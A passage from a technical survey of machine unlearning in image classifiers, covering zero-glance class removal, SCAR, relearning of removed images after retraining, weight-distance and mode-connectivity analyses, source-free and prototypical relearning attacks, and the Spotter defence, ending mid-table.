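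Singh and colleagues test the features but do not measure relearn time. They average the feature vectors of the available pictures in each class and give every test picture the label of the nearest average. On the unwanted classes, this prototype classifier reached 68.7% accuracy with the original ResNet-56, 47.8% with the altered one and 45.4% with the reference model. The removal is close to ideal if the goal is to match the reference model. But someone with the altered network and fifty pictures per class can label almost half of the unwanted pictures correctly, choosing among a hundred classes, without any training steps. If the target accuracy were 45%, the altered network and the reference model would both have a relearn time of zero.

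The method also worked with even less data. On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, three pictures per class were enough to cut accuracy on twenty unwanted species from 85.2% to 0.8%, while accuracy on the others fell by about two points. *Deep Unlearning* presents another method that works from small samples of the wanted and unwanted classes, but does not use gradients. It estimates which parts of each layer's activity belong to each group using singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors.

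### Unwanted pictures without the wanted ones

Sometimes the owner has pictures of the unwanted class, which the zero-glance setting forbids using. *Is Retain Set All You Need in Machine Unlearning?* (Bonato, Cotogni and Sabetta, 2024) introduced SCAR, which uses these pictures but none of the wanted classes. In place of the wanted pictures, SCAR needs about 10,000 photographs from another dataset, plus the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix of each class's feature vectors, which the owner has to save when first training the network.

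SCAR takes each unwanted picture and finds the other class whose features are nearest, using the Mahalanobis distance

$$d_M = \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu)^\top \hat{S}^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu)}$$

where $\hat{S}$ is a normalized version of the covariance matrix. This distance takes into account how the features of a class vary together. Training then moves the unwanted picture's features towards that nearest class. At the same time, it keeps the network's predictions on the outside photographs close to those of the original network, so that the rest of its behaviour changes little. The covariance seems to matter less than one might expect. On CIFAR-100, ordinary straight-line distance gave 72.5% accuracy on the wanted classes and 2.7% on the unwanted one, compared with 72.9% and 2.0% for the full method.

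The kind of photograph hardly matters either. Two thousand assorted pictures from the internet worked about as well as 10,000 from ImageNet, a large photo collection. But when Bonato and colleagues used pure noise, accuracy on the wanted classes fell from 77.6% in the original network to 16.6%. The noise method of Chundawat and colleagues had similarly failed on the wanted classes.

On CIFAR-10, SCAR did better, with 87.7% accuracy on the wanted classes (88.6% originally) and 1.0% on the unwanted one. A "self-forget" version needs no samples of the unwanted class and instead uses the outside photographs that the original network assigns to that class. Its accuracies were 87.2% and 1.2%, respectively. Bonato and colleagues say that this version needs no specific information saved from training, such as gradient updates, but its loss function is unchanged and still includes the class means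 and covariances.

The comparison of SCAR with other methods reports accuracies and a score that combines them, but not relearn time. This omission matters because SCAR stops once accuracy on the unwanted pictures reaches zero, and a picture can be classified as a neighbouring class while its features remain easy to tell apart from those of that class's own pictures.

### Later tests and confused names

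A result from 2026 shows why the gap matters. In the SCAR comparison, training on random labels also reduced accuracy on the unwanted CIFAR-10 class to under 1%, but the linear probe of Gao, Unal and colleagues recovered the class almost completely after this kind of intervention. The relearn times and index values given here for impair-and-repair, the noise method and gated transfer come from the researchers who proposed those methods.

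In later papers, a score labelled "GKT" (gated knowledge transfer) could belong to either of two methods described in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, the noise method or gated transfer. Their accuracies on the wanted CIFAR-10 classes were 20.5% and 82.0%, respectively. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for evaluating unlearning methods, uses the abbreviation GKT but describes the noise method. *Jellyfish* (2026) distinguishes the two and calls the noise method EMMN.

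"Zero-shot" also has several meanings. Chundawat and colleagues use it to mean having no training pictures. Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, use it for the much easier case where the owner has the trained network and the data to remove. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) replaces the missing pictures of wanted classes with adversarial samples (images altered to change a network's prediction) and confines the weight changes to a subspace to avoid removing more than intended.

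### What "no samples" assumes

When the owner has no pictures of the unwanted class, a removal method needs another source of information about what to remove. The table lists the data each method needs and the source it uses.

| Method | Unwanted pictures | Wanted pictures | Other material | Signal for the unwanted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impair and repair | none | a fraction of the training set | none | the network's score for the class |
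| Noise for both groups | none | none | none | the network's score for the class |
| Gated transfer | none for training, some to decide when to stop | none for training, some to decide when to stop | none | the teacher's probability for the class |
| Singh and colleagues | a few | a few | none | labelled pictures and the class's score |
| SCAR | yes | none | outside photographs, class statistics | the pictures themselves |
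| SCAR, self-forget | none | none | outside photographs, class statistics | the original network's labels |

Every method that uses no unwanted pictures relies on the network's own output for the class, which works because a trained network contains a rough description of what it recognises. Chundawat and colleagues showed this with a model inversion attack, which starts from a nearly blank image and adjusts the pixels to raise the score of a chosen class. For the digit 0, the attack produced circle-like patterns from their original MNIST network, but only random patterns from the network after gated transfer and from the reference model. *Source-Free Class Relearning* examines how the same kind of stored information may let a retrainer restore a class without data.

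The dependence is easy to see in the gradient that shapes the noise images. With the head described earlier, the gradient of the loss for class $y$ with respect to the pixels is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = J_\phi(x)^\top\Big(\sum_k p_k w_k - w_y\Big)$$

where $J_\phi(x)$ describes how the features change when the pixels do. What sets class $y$ apart in this expression is its own row of weights, $w_y$. A network that never learned to recognise trucks has no such row. The owner could add one with random weights, but the noise would then point away from a random direction in feature space that has nothing to do with trucks. Gated transfer breaks down as well. If the teacher has no probability for trucks, the filter has nothing to test, every image passes and the student simply copies the teacher.

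Deleting the class's row as a quick fix, without keeping a copy, causes the same problem and rules out removing the class without samples later.

The ordinary version of SCAR is a partial exception, since it works on the features of real pictures and doesn't need a score for the class. It might be able to push the features of a never-learned class in among those of the wanted classes. It would need samples of the unwanted class and a different stopping rule, because accuracy on a class with no label is zero from the start. Bonato and colleagues did not test this kind of prevention, which would assume full access to the unwanted pictures.

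Teaching the network about trucks first and then removing them would not help either. Removal can at best produce a network like the reference model, and a network that never saw a truck is already such a network. The same limit applies to held-out classes. Tarun and colleagues make separate noise for each class they want to remove, so noise made for trucks contains no information about ships. Making ships slow to learn would require either some information about ships or a change that carries over from other classes.

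## Removed images that return when the network is trained on other data

The relearn times above all come from retraining that included pictures of the removed class. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network can recover removed images without retraining on them. They removed selected training images, not whole classes, from small classifiers, then trained the networks further on only the remaining training images. In many of these networks, accuracy on the removed images rose from about 50% to nearly 100%.

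### Single images instead of a class

Siddiqui and colleagues removed 500 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training pictures of airplanes, so the network must still use the airplane label for the other 4,500. The reference model can label some of the removed pictures correctly because they resemble the remaining ones. The target for removal is therefore the reference model's accuracy on the removed pictures, rather than zero.

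In this setting, removed material can also return without further training on the removed images. The remaining airplane images keep the airplane label in use, whereas if the whole class had been removed, further training on the wanted classes would keep lowering that class's bias. The results concern a network's memory of particular images, so an owner who removes the whole airplane class shouldn't expect its accuracy to return in the same way.

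Whether a recovery can be detected also depends on which images are removed. Siddiqui and colleagues ranked images by a consistency score, which measures how reliably networks label an image correctly when it isn't in their training data. When they removed the most typical airplanes, or airplanes picked at random, the reference model still labelled nearly all of them correctly, which left no room for a recovery. They therefore focused on the 500 least typical airplanes, where the reference model's accuracy was just under 50%. A network that labels nearly all of these correctly has very probably trained on them.

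### The networks and the removal methods

The main network was a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. The researchers repeated parts of the study with a ResNet-34 (about 21 million weights), with CIFAR-100, with a set of larger photographs called Imagenette, and with 500 atypical CIFAR-10 images drawn from all ten classes. The table lists the existing methods they compared, each of which ran for 100 epochs.

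| Method | What it does | Uses the removed images |
|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | alternates between raising the loss on the removed images and lowering it on the rest | yes |
| Random relabelling | gives each removed image a new random label at every step | yes |
| SCRUB | moves predictions on the removed images away from the original network's, and keeps the others close | yes |
| Circuit Breakers | does much the same to the vectors inside two intermediate layers | yes |
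| Selective Synaptic Dampening | shrinks weights that matter most to the removed images, then trains on the rest | yes |
| Catastrophic forgetting | trains on the remaining images with strong weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero | no |
| L1-sparse | the same, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights | no |
| Weight attenuation | halves every weight, then trains on the remaining images | no |
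| Weight dropout | sets a random 20% of the weights to zero, then trains on the remaining images | no |

Retraining lasted ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the original rate. It used the remaining images plus 0, 10 or 100 of the removed ones. The researchers always measured accuracy on removed images that were not used in the retraining. They retrained the reference model the same way, and considered a removal lasting if the altered network was then no more accurate on those images than the reference model.

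### Recovery without the removed images

SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling reduced accuracy on the atypical airplanes to around the reference model's level, so the removal looked complete. Ten epochs of training on the remaining images then raised it to nearly 100%, while the reference model's accuracy barely changed with the same training. If the recovery had happened because more training on ordinary airplanes helps a network recognise odd ones, the reference model would have improved too. The difference must come from something that was still in the altered weights.

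Many altered networks again reached nearly 100% accuracy on the 500 images drawn from all classes. The reference model's accuracy remained very low even with 100 of the removed images added to its training, so learning one odd picture evidently doesn't help much with another.

Someone who retrains the network without the owner's training images is at some disadvantage, even with plenty of other airplane pictures. When Siddiqui and colleagues retrained the SCRUB network on CIFAR-10's test images instead, the recovery was somewhat weaker, especially with few or no removed images in the mix.

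The owner would not have discovered this problem by running a membership-inference attack. The simple version that the researchers tried was correct 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the reference model, where chance is 50%. It did much better than chance only on random relabelling, where it was correct 94.8% of the time.

The Imagenette results are less clear. SCRUB had not matched the reference model even before retraining, with 85.7% accuracy on the removed images compared with the reference model's 67.5%. After retraining on the remaining images, SCRUB's accuracy rose to 93.4% and the reference model's fell to 63.5%. The paper's text gives the reference model's accuracy as close to 50% here, but its table shows between 63% and 68%. All the experiments are single runs without error bars, which is not a serious problem for a jump from 50% to 100% but makes small differences between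 methods hard to interpret.

### Distance and the path between two networks

Catastrophic forgetting and L1-sparse resisted the retraining more than SCRUB, Circuit Breakers or random relabelling. Siddiqui and colleagues examined the networks' weights to find out why. They suspected that the weights of the vulnerable networks had not moved far enough from those of the original.

Their first measure is the L2 distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the altered weights $\theta_1$:

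$$\lVert\theta_1-\theta_0\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_{1,i}-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

The other is linear mode connectivity, which concerns the networks that lie on a straight line between the two:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, give the usual condition for two networks to be connected: the loss along the path never rises above the straight line between the losses at the two ends, $L(\theta(t))\le(1-t)L(\theta_0)+tL(\theta_1)$. A rise above that line is called a barrier. Siddiqui and colleagues plotted accuracy along the path instead of loss, so barriers appear as dips in their plots.

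A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, can illustrate both measures. It multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and the correct output is six times the input. The original weights are (2, 3). The errors below are squared errors for an input of 1.

| Altered weights | Distance from (2, 3) | Error at the altered weights | Error halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 2.7) | $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.3^2}=0.36$ | 0.0036 | 0.0002 |
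| (−2, −3) | $\sqrt{4^2+6^2}=7.21$ | 0 | 36 |

The first altered network is close to the original and connected to it. The second gives the same perfect answers as the original, since −2 times −3 is also 6, but a large barrier separates the two because the halfway point between them is (0, 0), which turns every input into zero.

In the ResNet-18 experiments, the methods that failed worst had moved the weights only a little, while catastrophic forgetting and L1-sparse had moved them further. The path from the original network to SCRUB's had no barrier, but the paths to the two more resistant networks and to the reference model did. A plausible reason is that retraining on the remaining images moves the weights towards low loss on those images, and the original weights also have low loss on them. If the original weights are nearby, with no barrier in between, the network can easily drift back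 to them and recover the removed images.

### Moving the weights on purpose

Siddiqui and colleagues then designed three methods to increase the distance or create a barrier.

Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then trains the network on the remaining images. Golatkar and colleagues set out to improve on the crude method of adding the same amount of noise to every weight, but in Weight Distortion the later training repairs much of the damage. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the weights a Euclidean distance of about $0.02\times\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx 66$.

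Weight Dist Reg rewards distance directly. It trains on the remaining images to minimize, in effect,

$$L_{\text{remaining}}(\theta)-\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly to push the weights away from the original.

Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) instead aims to create a loss barrier between the current weights and the original ones. It lowers the loss on the remaining images at the current weights and raises the loss on all the images at the midpoint between the two sets of weights. CBFT needs the removed images for this, but the other two methods don't, so an owner who has already deleted the images could still apply either of those.

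Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg moved the weights furthest and resisted retraining best. CBFT created the largest barrier but moved the weights relatively little, and it was clearly less resistant on CIFAR-10. The researchers concluded that distance predicts resistance more reliably than barrier size, although CBFT resisted well on CIFAR-100. Applied as a second stage, Weight Dist Reg and CBFT also made networks already treated with SCRUB or Circuit Breakers substantially more resistant. TAR, a method from language-model research that trains against simulated retraining, added no resistance when used the same way.

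The next table compares Weight Distortion with catastrophic forgetting on the atypical airplanes. All figures are accuracies in percent, and the retraining used only the remaining images.

| Method | Epochs of intervention | Test set, before retraining | Removed images, before | Test set, after retraining | Removed images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | 1 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 |
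| Catastrophic forgetting | 30 | 91.7 | 77.8 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 100 | 88.2 | 41.8 | 92.8 | 66.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 84.5 | 43.5 | 90.1 | 61.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 86.0 | 45.8 | 89.6 | 58.6 |

Weight Distortion gains almost all of its resistance to relearning in the first epoch, whereas catastrophic forgetting needs all 100 epochs. Neither method prevents relearning completely, since both networks end up with higher accuracy than the reference model, which scores just under 50%.

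Weight Distortion helps keep removed images from returning, but it lowers accuracy on everything else. One epoch of catastrophic forgetting removes nothing, so its test accuracy of 93.8% is a fair estimate of the original network's. Weight Distortion scores eight or nine points lower before retraining and about four points lower afterwards. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same trade-off across methods, with the most resistant networks also the least accurate. Some of the resistance may even result from the lost accuracy, because a weaker network will probably get the atypical images wrong first.

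The computing time is harder to justify. A hundred epochs of most of these methods took about two and a half hours on one graphics card, compared with about three hours to train the original network. An owner with that much time might as well train the reference model, which removes the images exactly. A single epoch of Weight Distortion should take only a minute or two, but Jordan's recipe trains a CIFAR-10 network from scratch in seconds, though on a faster chip. For networks this small, the methods are mainly useful for studying what makes removal last.

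### Does distance cause the resistance?

The evidence that distance contributes to resistance is stronger than a correlation, because the researchers changed the distance deliberately and resistance changed with it. Training on the remaining images with no penalty on the weights did not remove the atypical airplanes at all, while adding a reward for distance produced one of their two most resistant networks. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the same association in language models, where the method that changed the weights most was also the hardest to reverse.

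Yet distance alone can't make recovery slow. In the two-weight example, (−2, −3) is far from (2, 3) and behind a large barrier, but training from one point mirrors training from the other at every step, so both networks learn equally fast. Real networks have a similar symmetry. An owner could shuffle the order of the units inside each hidden layer of the SCRUB network, moving their incoming and outgoing weights with them. This would put the network far from the original without changing its outputs or its speed of recovery.

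Rewarding distance carries a subtler risk in a ResNet, whose layers use batch normalization. This rescales each layer's outputs to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before it by ten leaves the network's predictions practically unchanged. The multiplication greatly increases the distance, but it also makes the gradient for those weights ten times smaller. Each step of plain gradient descent then has a hundredth of its former effect relative to the size of the weights. If Weight Dist Reg gained some of its distance in this way, part of its resistance would depend on the learning rate, and a retrainer could remove that part by scaling the weights back down. Testing only at the low rate of 0.00001 can't rule this out. The accuracy of the most resistant networks stayed nearly flat during retraining, which suggests that more of the same training would not have overcome their resistance,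 but a higher rate might have.

The ResNet-34 results also suggest that the method is sensitive to its settings. According to the paper's appendix, Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable to retraining with settings copied from the ResNet-18, although the same passage later lists it among the highly robust methods.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that small language models with almost identical outputs can relearn unwanted material at different speeds. They trained two students to copy the outputs of a reference model that had never learned the unwanted material, which was Korean text in one setting and multiplication and division in another. One student started from the weights of a network that had learned the material, and the other started from random weights. Both ended up with outputs almost identical to the reference model's. But when the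 researchers trained them on the unwanted material for 500 steps, the student with the old weights relearned it quickly at every learning rate they tried, while the student with random weights took about as long as the reference model. The researchers also tested starting points between these two by mixing noise into an altered network's weights before repairing it. With more noise, the network relearned more slowly, but the repair took more computing.

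The random student started far from the old weights, but it also started without anything those weights had stored, so this experiment alone can't separate the two explanations. The shuffled network is also far from the old weights and still relearns fast, so together the two results suggest that stored material is what makes relearning fast. Distance is then a rough measure of how much of that material is gone, because noise and strong penalties destroy part of what the original training built and also move the weights a long way. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) destroys more of it by repeatedly mixing the current weights with random ones, which after enough rounds leaves them looking freshly initialized.

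Distance can be a very rough guide to how much a model will recover. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared removal methods on language models. Two of the methods, NPO and RMU, moved a model by nearly the same distance (0.75 and 0.77), but after retraining the recovery score rose by 0.12 for NPO and by 0.42 for RMU. Across 30 altered models, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a larger distance always went with less recovery. Without the models produced by their own method, the correlation was only −0.10.

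They argue that it matters more which weights move. Their alternative measure compares the squared change in each weight, $D$, with estimates of how much more that weight matters to the removed material than to the rest ($\mathcal F$), and the reverse ($\mathcal R$):

$$\cos(\mathcal F,D)-\cos(\mathcal R,D)$$

The score is high when an intervention changes the weights that the removed material depends on and leaves the others unchanged. Its rank correlation with recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 when Chen and colleagues excluded their own method. The score separates targeted changes from diffuse ones much better than it ranks the diffuse ones, and it was tested only on language models.

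Their explanation could apply to image classifiers too. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\delta_i x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the signal arriving at the weight and $\delta_i$ is the error passed back from the output. If the remaining images never activate input $j$, then $x_j$ is zero and training on them can't undo a change to that weight. If ordinary airplanes do activate it, they may pull it back towards its old value. SCRUB's changes could be of this second kind, which would explain how the removed airplanes return when the network trains on other airplanes. The protection weakens once the retrainer has some of the removed images, because those images activate the inputs that the remaining ones leave silent.

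## Recovering a class by changing only the last layer

Siddiqui and colleagues retrained whole networks on real pictures to bring removed images back. A retrainer can sometimes restore an entire class without any pictures by changing only the last layer. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri turn this into an audit that an owner can run before releasing a network. The auditor has the altered network's weights and knows which class the owner removed, but has no copy of the original network.

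### Random points in place of pictures

The audit does not change the feature extractor. The head's only input is a feature vector, so an auditor can train it on vectors that don't come from images.

Suppose the owner has removed trucks from a CIFAR-10 network. The auditor draws random vectors with standard normal entries and runs them through the head until it has assigned 500,000 to each of the nine wanted classes. For each class, the 500 vectors with the highest softmax probability keep their label, and the 500 with the lowest get the label "truck". The auditor then trains the head on these 4,500 wanted-class vectors and 4,500 truck vectors, using ordinary gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss. Drawing and sorting the vectors took under two seconds for CIFAR-10 and a few minutes for CIFAR-100.

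The low-confidence vectors lie near the boundaries between wanted classes. They aren't meant to imitate trucks, but the audit works if real truck pictures produce vectors in similar places once the network has stopped predicting "truck". Dehghani and colleagues checked this for Bad Teacher, a removal method that trains the network to copy an incompetent network on the unwanted pictures and a competent one on the rest. The altered networks gave correctly classified wanted pictures an average probability of 0.96 and the unwanted pictures 0.26.

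Deleting the truck row of the last layer before release doesn't prevent recovery. In a Bad Teacher network without class 7 (horses), the audit raised accuracy on horses to 98.7% when it started from the released row and 98.8% when it started from a random row.

The audit may still need some real data, because training stops when performance on a held-out validation set no longer improves, and the auditor keeps the best head. If that set contains real pictures, the auditor needs them to decide when to stop, as with gated transfer, but not to update the weights.

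### What the alignment condition covers

The theory behind the audit concerns a single gradient step. Let $z$ be the feature vector of a real truck, and let $w_f$ and $w_j$ be the head's rows for trucks and for a wanted class $j$. Ignoring biases, the truck scores higher as a truck than as class $j$ when the margin $(w_f-w_j)^\top z$ is positive. A step on a random vector $s$ labelled "truck" adds $\eta(1-p_f(s))\,s$ to $w_f$ and subtracts $\eta\,p_j(s)\,s$ from $w_j$. Averaged over the random vectors and over real trucks, the margin changes by

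$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p_f(s)+p_j(s))\,s\big]^\top\mu_E=\eta\,(\mu_S^\top\mu_E+r_j)$$

where $\mu_S$ is the mean of the random vectors labelled "truck" and $\mu_E$ is the mean feature vector of real trucks. The remainder $r_j$ is the error from treating the factor $1-p_f(s)+p_j(s)$ as 1. Proposition 1 in the paper follows directly: the average margin grows if $\mu_S^\top\mu_E+r_j>0$, and $\mu_S^\top\mu_E>|r_j|$ is enough to guarantee it. In words, the average random vector and the average truck must point less than a right angle apart, by enough to outweigh the error. In the one network where Dehghani and colleagues measured the factor, it averaged 1.013.

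This guarantees little about the final head. The average margin can grow but stay negative, and it can grow while the margins of many individual truck pictures shrink. The condition also ignores the wanted pictures. A step in a direction that all pictures share would raise the truck score for cats and dogs too, and only the vectors kept for the wanted classes counteract that. An auditor without truck pictures can't check the condition, because $\mu_E$ comes from real ones.

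Dehghani and colleagues found that alignment, measured on real test pictures, predicted recovery poorly. In the Bad Teacher networks, $\mu_S^\top\mu_E$ was slightly negative for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, yet almost every class recovered almost fully. In the SCRUB network without class 1 (cars), alignment was +1.44, but accuracy on cars reached only about a fifth. Neither result contradicts the proposition, which gives a sufficient condition for one step and doesn't cover the hundreds of steps that follow.

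### The Relearning Score and its correction

An auditor could restore trucks trivially by labelling every picture "truck". The Relearning Score therefore combines the rise on the unwanted class with the damage to the wanted ones. With accuracies written as fractions,

$$R_w=1-\max(0,\ \text{fall on wanted classes}),\qquad R_u=\max(0,\ \text{rise on the unwanted class})$$

$$RS=\frac{2R_wR_u}{R_w+R_u}$$

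If wanted accuracy starts at 95%, the head that classifies everything as a truck has $R_u=1$ and $R_w=0.05$, for a score of about 0.1. But a partial recovery can still score fairly high. With no damage to the wanted classes, the score equals $2R_u/(1+R_u)$, so recovering one truck in three gives a score of 0.5.

As with the linear probe, a high score doesn't show that the removal left anything behind, because good general features also help with classes the network never saw. On CIFAR-10 reference models, the audit raised average accuracy on the missing class from zero to 32.7%, and to 54.1% for the easiest class. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the reference model's score for the same class:

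$$\Delta RS=RS_{\text{altered}}-RS_{\text{reference}}$$

A positive difference means that the class was easier to recover than to teach to a network that had never seen it. A high score with a difference near zero reflects only the quality of the features.

The correction matters even more for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the audit raised the reference model's accuracy on a removed class to 84.6% on average. Transformers of this size usually start from weights trained on a much larger photo collection. If these did, that earlier training may have included images of the removed class. Subtracting the reference model's score could then hide leftover knowledge of the class as well as correct for good features.

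Random vectors can teach a network to recognise trucks without any pictures of them. A plausible explanation is that the head learns to predict "truck" whenever no wanted class fits well. This works on CIFAR-10's test set because it has only ten classes, so any picture that doesn't belong to the other nine is a truck. A picture of a tractor or a piano might get the same label. Testing the recovered head on pictures from outside the ten classes would show how much of the recovery comes from this default.

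### Results by removal method

Dehghani and colleagues tested ten removal methods, removing one class at a time, on every class in CIFAR-10 and ten chosen classes from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The table shows the ResNet-18 results for seven of the methods after the audit, giving average accuracy on the removed class in percent, then the largest $\Delta RS$ for any class in brackets. SalUn uses random labels but changes only the weights most relevant to the unwanted class. DELETE masks the score for that class and trains the network to keep the original network's probabilities for the other classes.

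| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 32.7 | 46.7 | 39.4 |
| Trained further on wanted classes | 32.0 (+0.18) | 33.5 (+0.25) | 37.8 (+0.14) |
| NegGrad+ | 23.1 (+0.11) | 69.3 (+0.43) | 30.6 (+0.09) |
| SCRUB | 33.2 (+0.12) | 75.0 (+0.43) | 35.8 (+0.28) |
| Random labels | 71.6 (+0.58) | 81.9 (+0.51) | 49.6 (+0.25) |
| SalUn | 80.9 (+0.55) | 35.7 (+0.08) | 22.8 (+0.14) |
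| DELETE | 95.2 (+0.75) | 61.4 (+0.37) | 33.8 (+0.21) |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2 (+0.77) | 97.1 (+0.58) | 44.2 (+0.41) |

On CIFAR-10, DELETE and Bad Teacher hid the truck class without removing much of it. Accuracy on trucks was at or near zero before the audit, which restored it to about the original network's 94.7%. Bad Teacher may have made the audit easier. Training the altered network to copy an incompetent one makes its predictions uncertain for trucks in particular, and the audit assigns the label "truck" to inputs for which the head's predictions are uncertain.

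NegGrad+, SCRUB and further training on the wanted classes held up on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ and SCRUB did not hold up but SalUn did well, so a method's result on one dataset does little to predict its result on another. In the CIFAR-100 audit, recovering the class also lowered accuracy on the wanted classes, by nearly eight points for the reference model and by two to eight points for most altered networks.

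Each bracketed number is the maximum over ten classes, so it makes the method look worse than it typically is. All the bracketed numbers are positive on TinyImageNet, yet eight of the ten methods had lower average accuracy on the removed class than the reference model. On CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ scored below the reference model for seven of the ten classes. The largest gap was for class 2 (birds), where it scored 0.21 and the reference model scored 0.63.

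Like a very high Anamnesis Index, a strongly negative difference is a failure if the goal is removal but may be good if the goal is prevention, at least against someone who changes only the head. But the NegGrad+ networks averaged 88.6% on the wanted classes, compared with 95.2% for the reference models, so some of this resistance may come from features that are worse overall.

Negative differences also appear when the owner removes two classes at once, but in that case they are misleading. After the removal of cars and frogs from CIFAR-10, the reference model scored 0.43. SCRUB scored zero, a difference of −0.43, and DELETE, which had scored at least 0.93 whenever a single class was removed, fell to 0.29. The auditor has to divide the low-confidence vectors between two labels using only the altered head's scores. If the head has mostly learned "none of the wanted classes", its scores can't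 separate cars from frogs. An attack that used five real pictures of each class showed that the audit had missed much of what remained in the DELETE model. It raised that model's accuracy on the two classes to 78.3%, while the reference model reached only 2.8%.

A low score can also come from how the auditor draws the vectors. For the Bad Teacher network without horses, replacing every entry with its absolute value kept the vectors the same length but cut recovered accuracy from 98.6% to 0.1%.

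### Five real pictures and no training

The attack that succeeded on DELETE comes from Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, who call it the Prototypical Relearning Attack. The retrainer takes $k$ pictures of the unwanted class, usually five, and averages their feature vectors into a prototype $p$. This prototype then becomes the class's new row in the head, blended with the row already there:

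$$w^\star=\alpha\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert}+(1-\alpha)\,w_f$$

The attack uses no gradient steps, so a class it restores has a relearn time of zero. Ha and colleagues choose $\alpha$ so that accuracy on the wanted classes falls by at most one percentage point, which makes the change hard to notice.

With one class removed from a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the attack correctly labelled 95.3% of that class's training pictures after SalUn, 83.8% after DELETE and 23.9% after Fisher forgetting. It also labelled 58.7% correctly in the reference model. Five labelled pictures are evidently enough to teach a partly new boundary, so only the accuracy above 58.7% suggests that a model retained information about the removed class.

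That reference figure is unstable. When Dehghani and colleagues ran the same attack on their own CIFAR-10 reference models, the figure averaged 10.5%. The choice of classes may explain some of the difference, and $\alpha$ may explain more. In tests by Ha and colleagues, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.6 cut the reference model's result from 58.7% to 2.2%, but SalUn's only from 97.4% to 76.2%. The apparent amount of leftover structure, measured as the gap between the two results, therefore nearly doubled because of a setting that the attacker chooses.

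Dehghani and colleagues removed one CIFAR-10 class at a time with further training, NegGrad+ or SCRUB. For all three methods, $\Delta RS$ under this attack was negative for every class. This agrees with the source-free audit's finding that the three methods left little that a new head could use.

### Scattering the class

A prototype works when the pictures of a class have similar feature vectors. Spotter, the defence that Ha and colleagues propose, breaks up that similarity. It trains the altered network to minimize

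$$\lambda_1 L_u+(1-\lambda_1)L_o+\lambda_2 L_{\text{sim}}$$

The term $L_u$ trains the network to match the original network's probabilities for each unwanted picture, after the unwanted class's probability is set to zero and the rest are rescaled. $L_o$ does the same for slightly altered copies of those pictures near the decision boundary, to limit damage to neighbouring wanted classes. $L_{\text{sim}}$ is the average cosine similarity between the feature vectors of pairs of unwanted pictures.

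A short calculation shows why the last term defeats an average. If $n$ feature vectors have length 1 and average cosine similarity $c$, their mean has squared length

$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,c$$

With five pictures and $c=0.9$, this is 0.92, so the mean is almost as long as each vector and points in their shared direction. With $c=0$, it is 0.2, which comes entirely from the $1/n$ term, and the mean reflects those five pictures rather than the class.

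The attack's success depends heavily on this term's weight, $\lambda_2$. On CIFAR-10, the attack recovered 62.1% of the unwanted pictures with $\lambda_2=0.1$ but only 0.2% with $\lambda_2=1$. Accuracy on the wanted test pictures was 94.0% in both cases, the same as in the original network. Adding Spotter to SalUn reduced the attack's success from 95.3% to 0.3%. More pictures hardly helped the attacker against that combination, as the best of 500 attempts with a hundred pictures each reached only 2.3%. Spotter also worked when Ha and colleagues removed 500 people from a face-recognition network, where the attack recovered 7.1%, compared with 78.9% for the reference model.

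Spotter thus falls far below the reference model, but Ha and colleagues say the reference model isn't their standard. They want a class that nobody can easily recover, which is close to prevention, but they measure only resistance to averaging. Scattered trucks may still form several small groups, and a row fitted to thousands of labelled trucks could combine directions that an average of five would miss. Ha and colleagues found a small leftover cluster after combining Spotter with SalUn, and note that a prototype taken from it could partly restore the class. A retrainer can also train the feature extractor to gather the trucks again, and finding out how long that takes would require measuring relearn time.

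Spotter needs pictures of the unwanted classes but not of the wanted ones. Its similarity term applies to each class separately, so there is no particular reason to expect that scattering trucks will also scatter ships, a held-out class.

### Linear probes and the labels behind them

The linear probe needs the most data of these tests, because it fits a new head to labelled training pictures of every class. Gao and colleagues explain why it often succeeds. In a well-trained classifier, each row of the head points in nearly the same direction as the average feature vector of its class, once the overall average is subtracted. After most removals, this is still true for the wanted classes. The unwanted class's row no longer points in that direction, but its features are still clustered together, so a new row is enough to recover the class. Gao and colleagues propose fixing each row at its class's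 average feature vector, so that the removal method has to move the features as well.

The next table gives probe accuracy on one removed class, in percent.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
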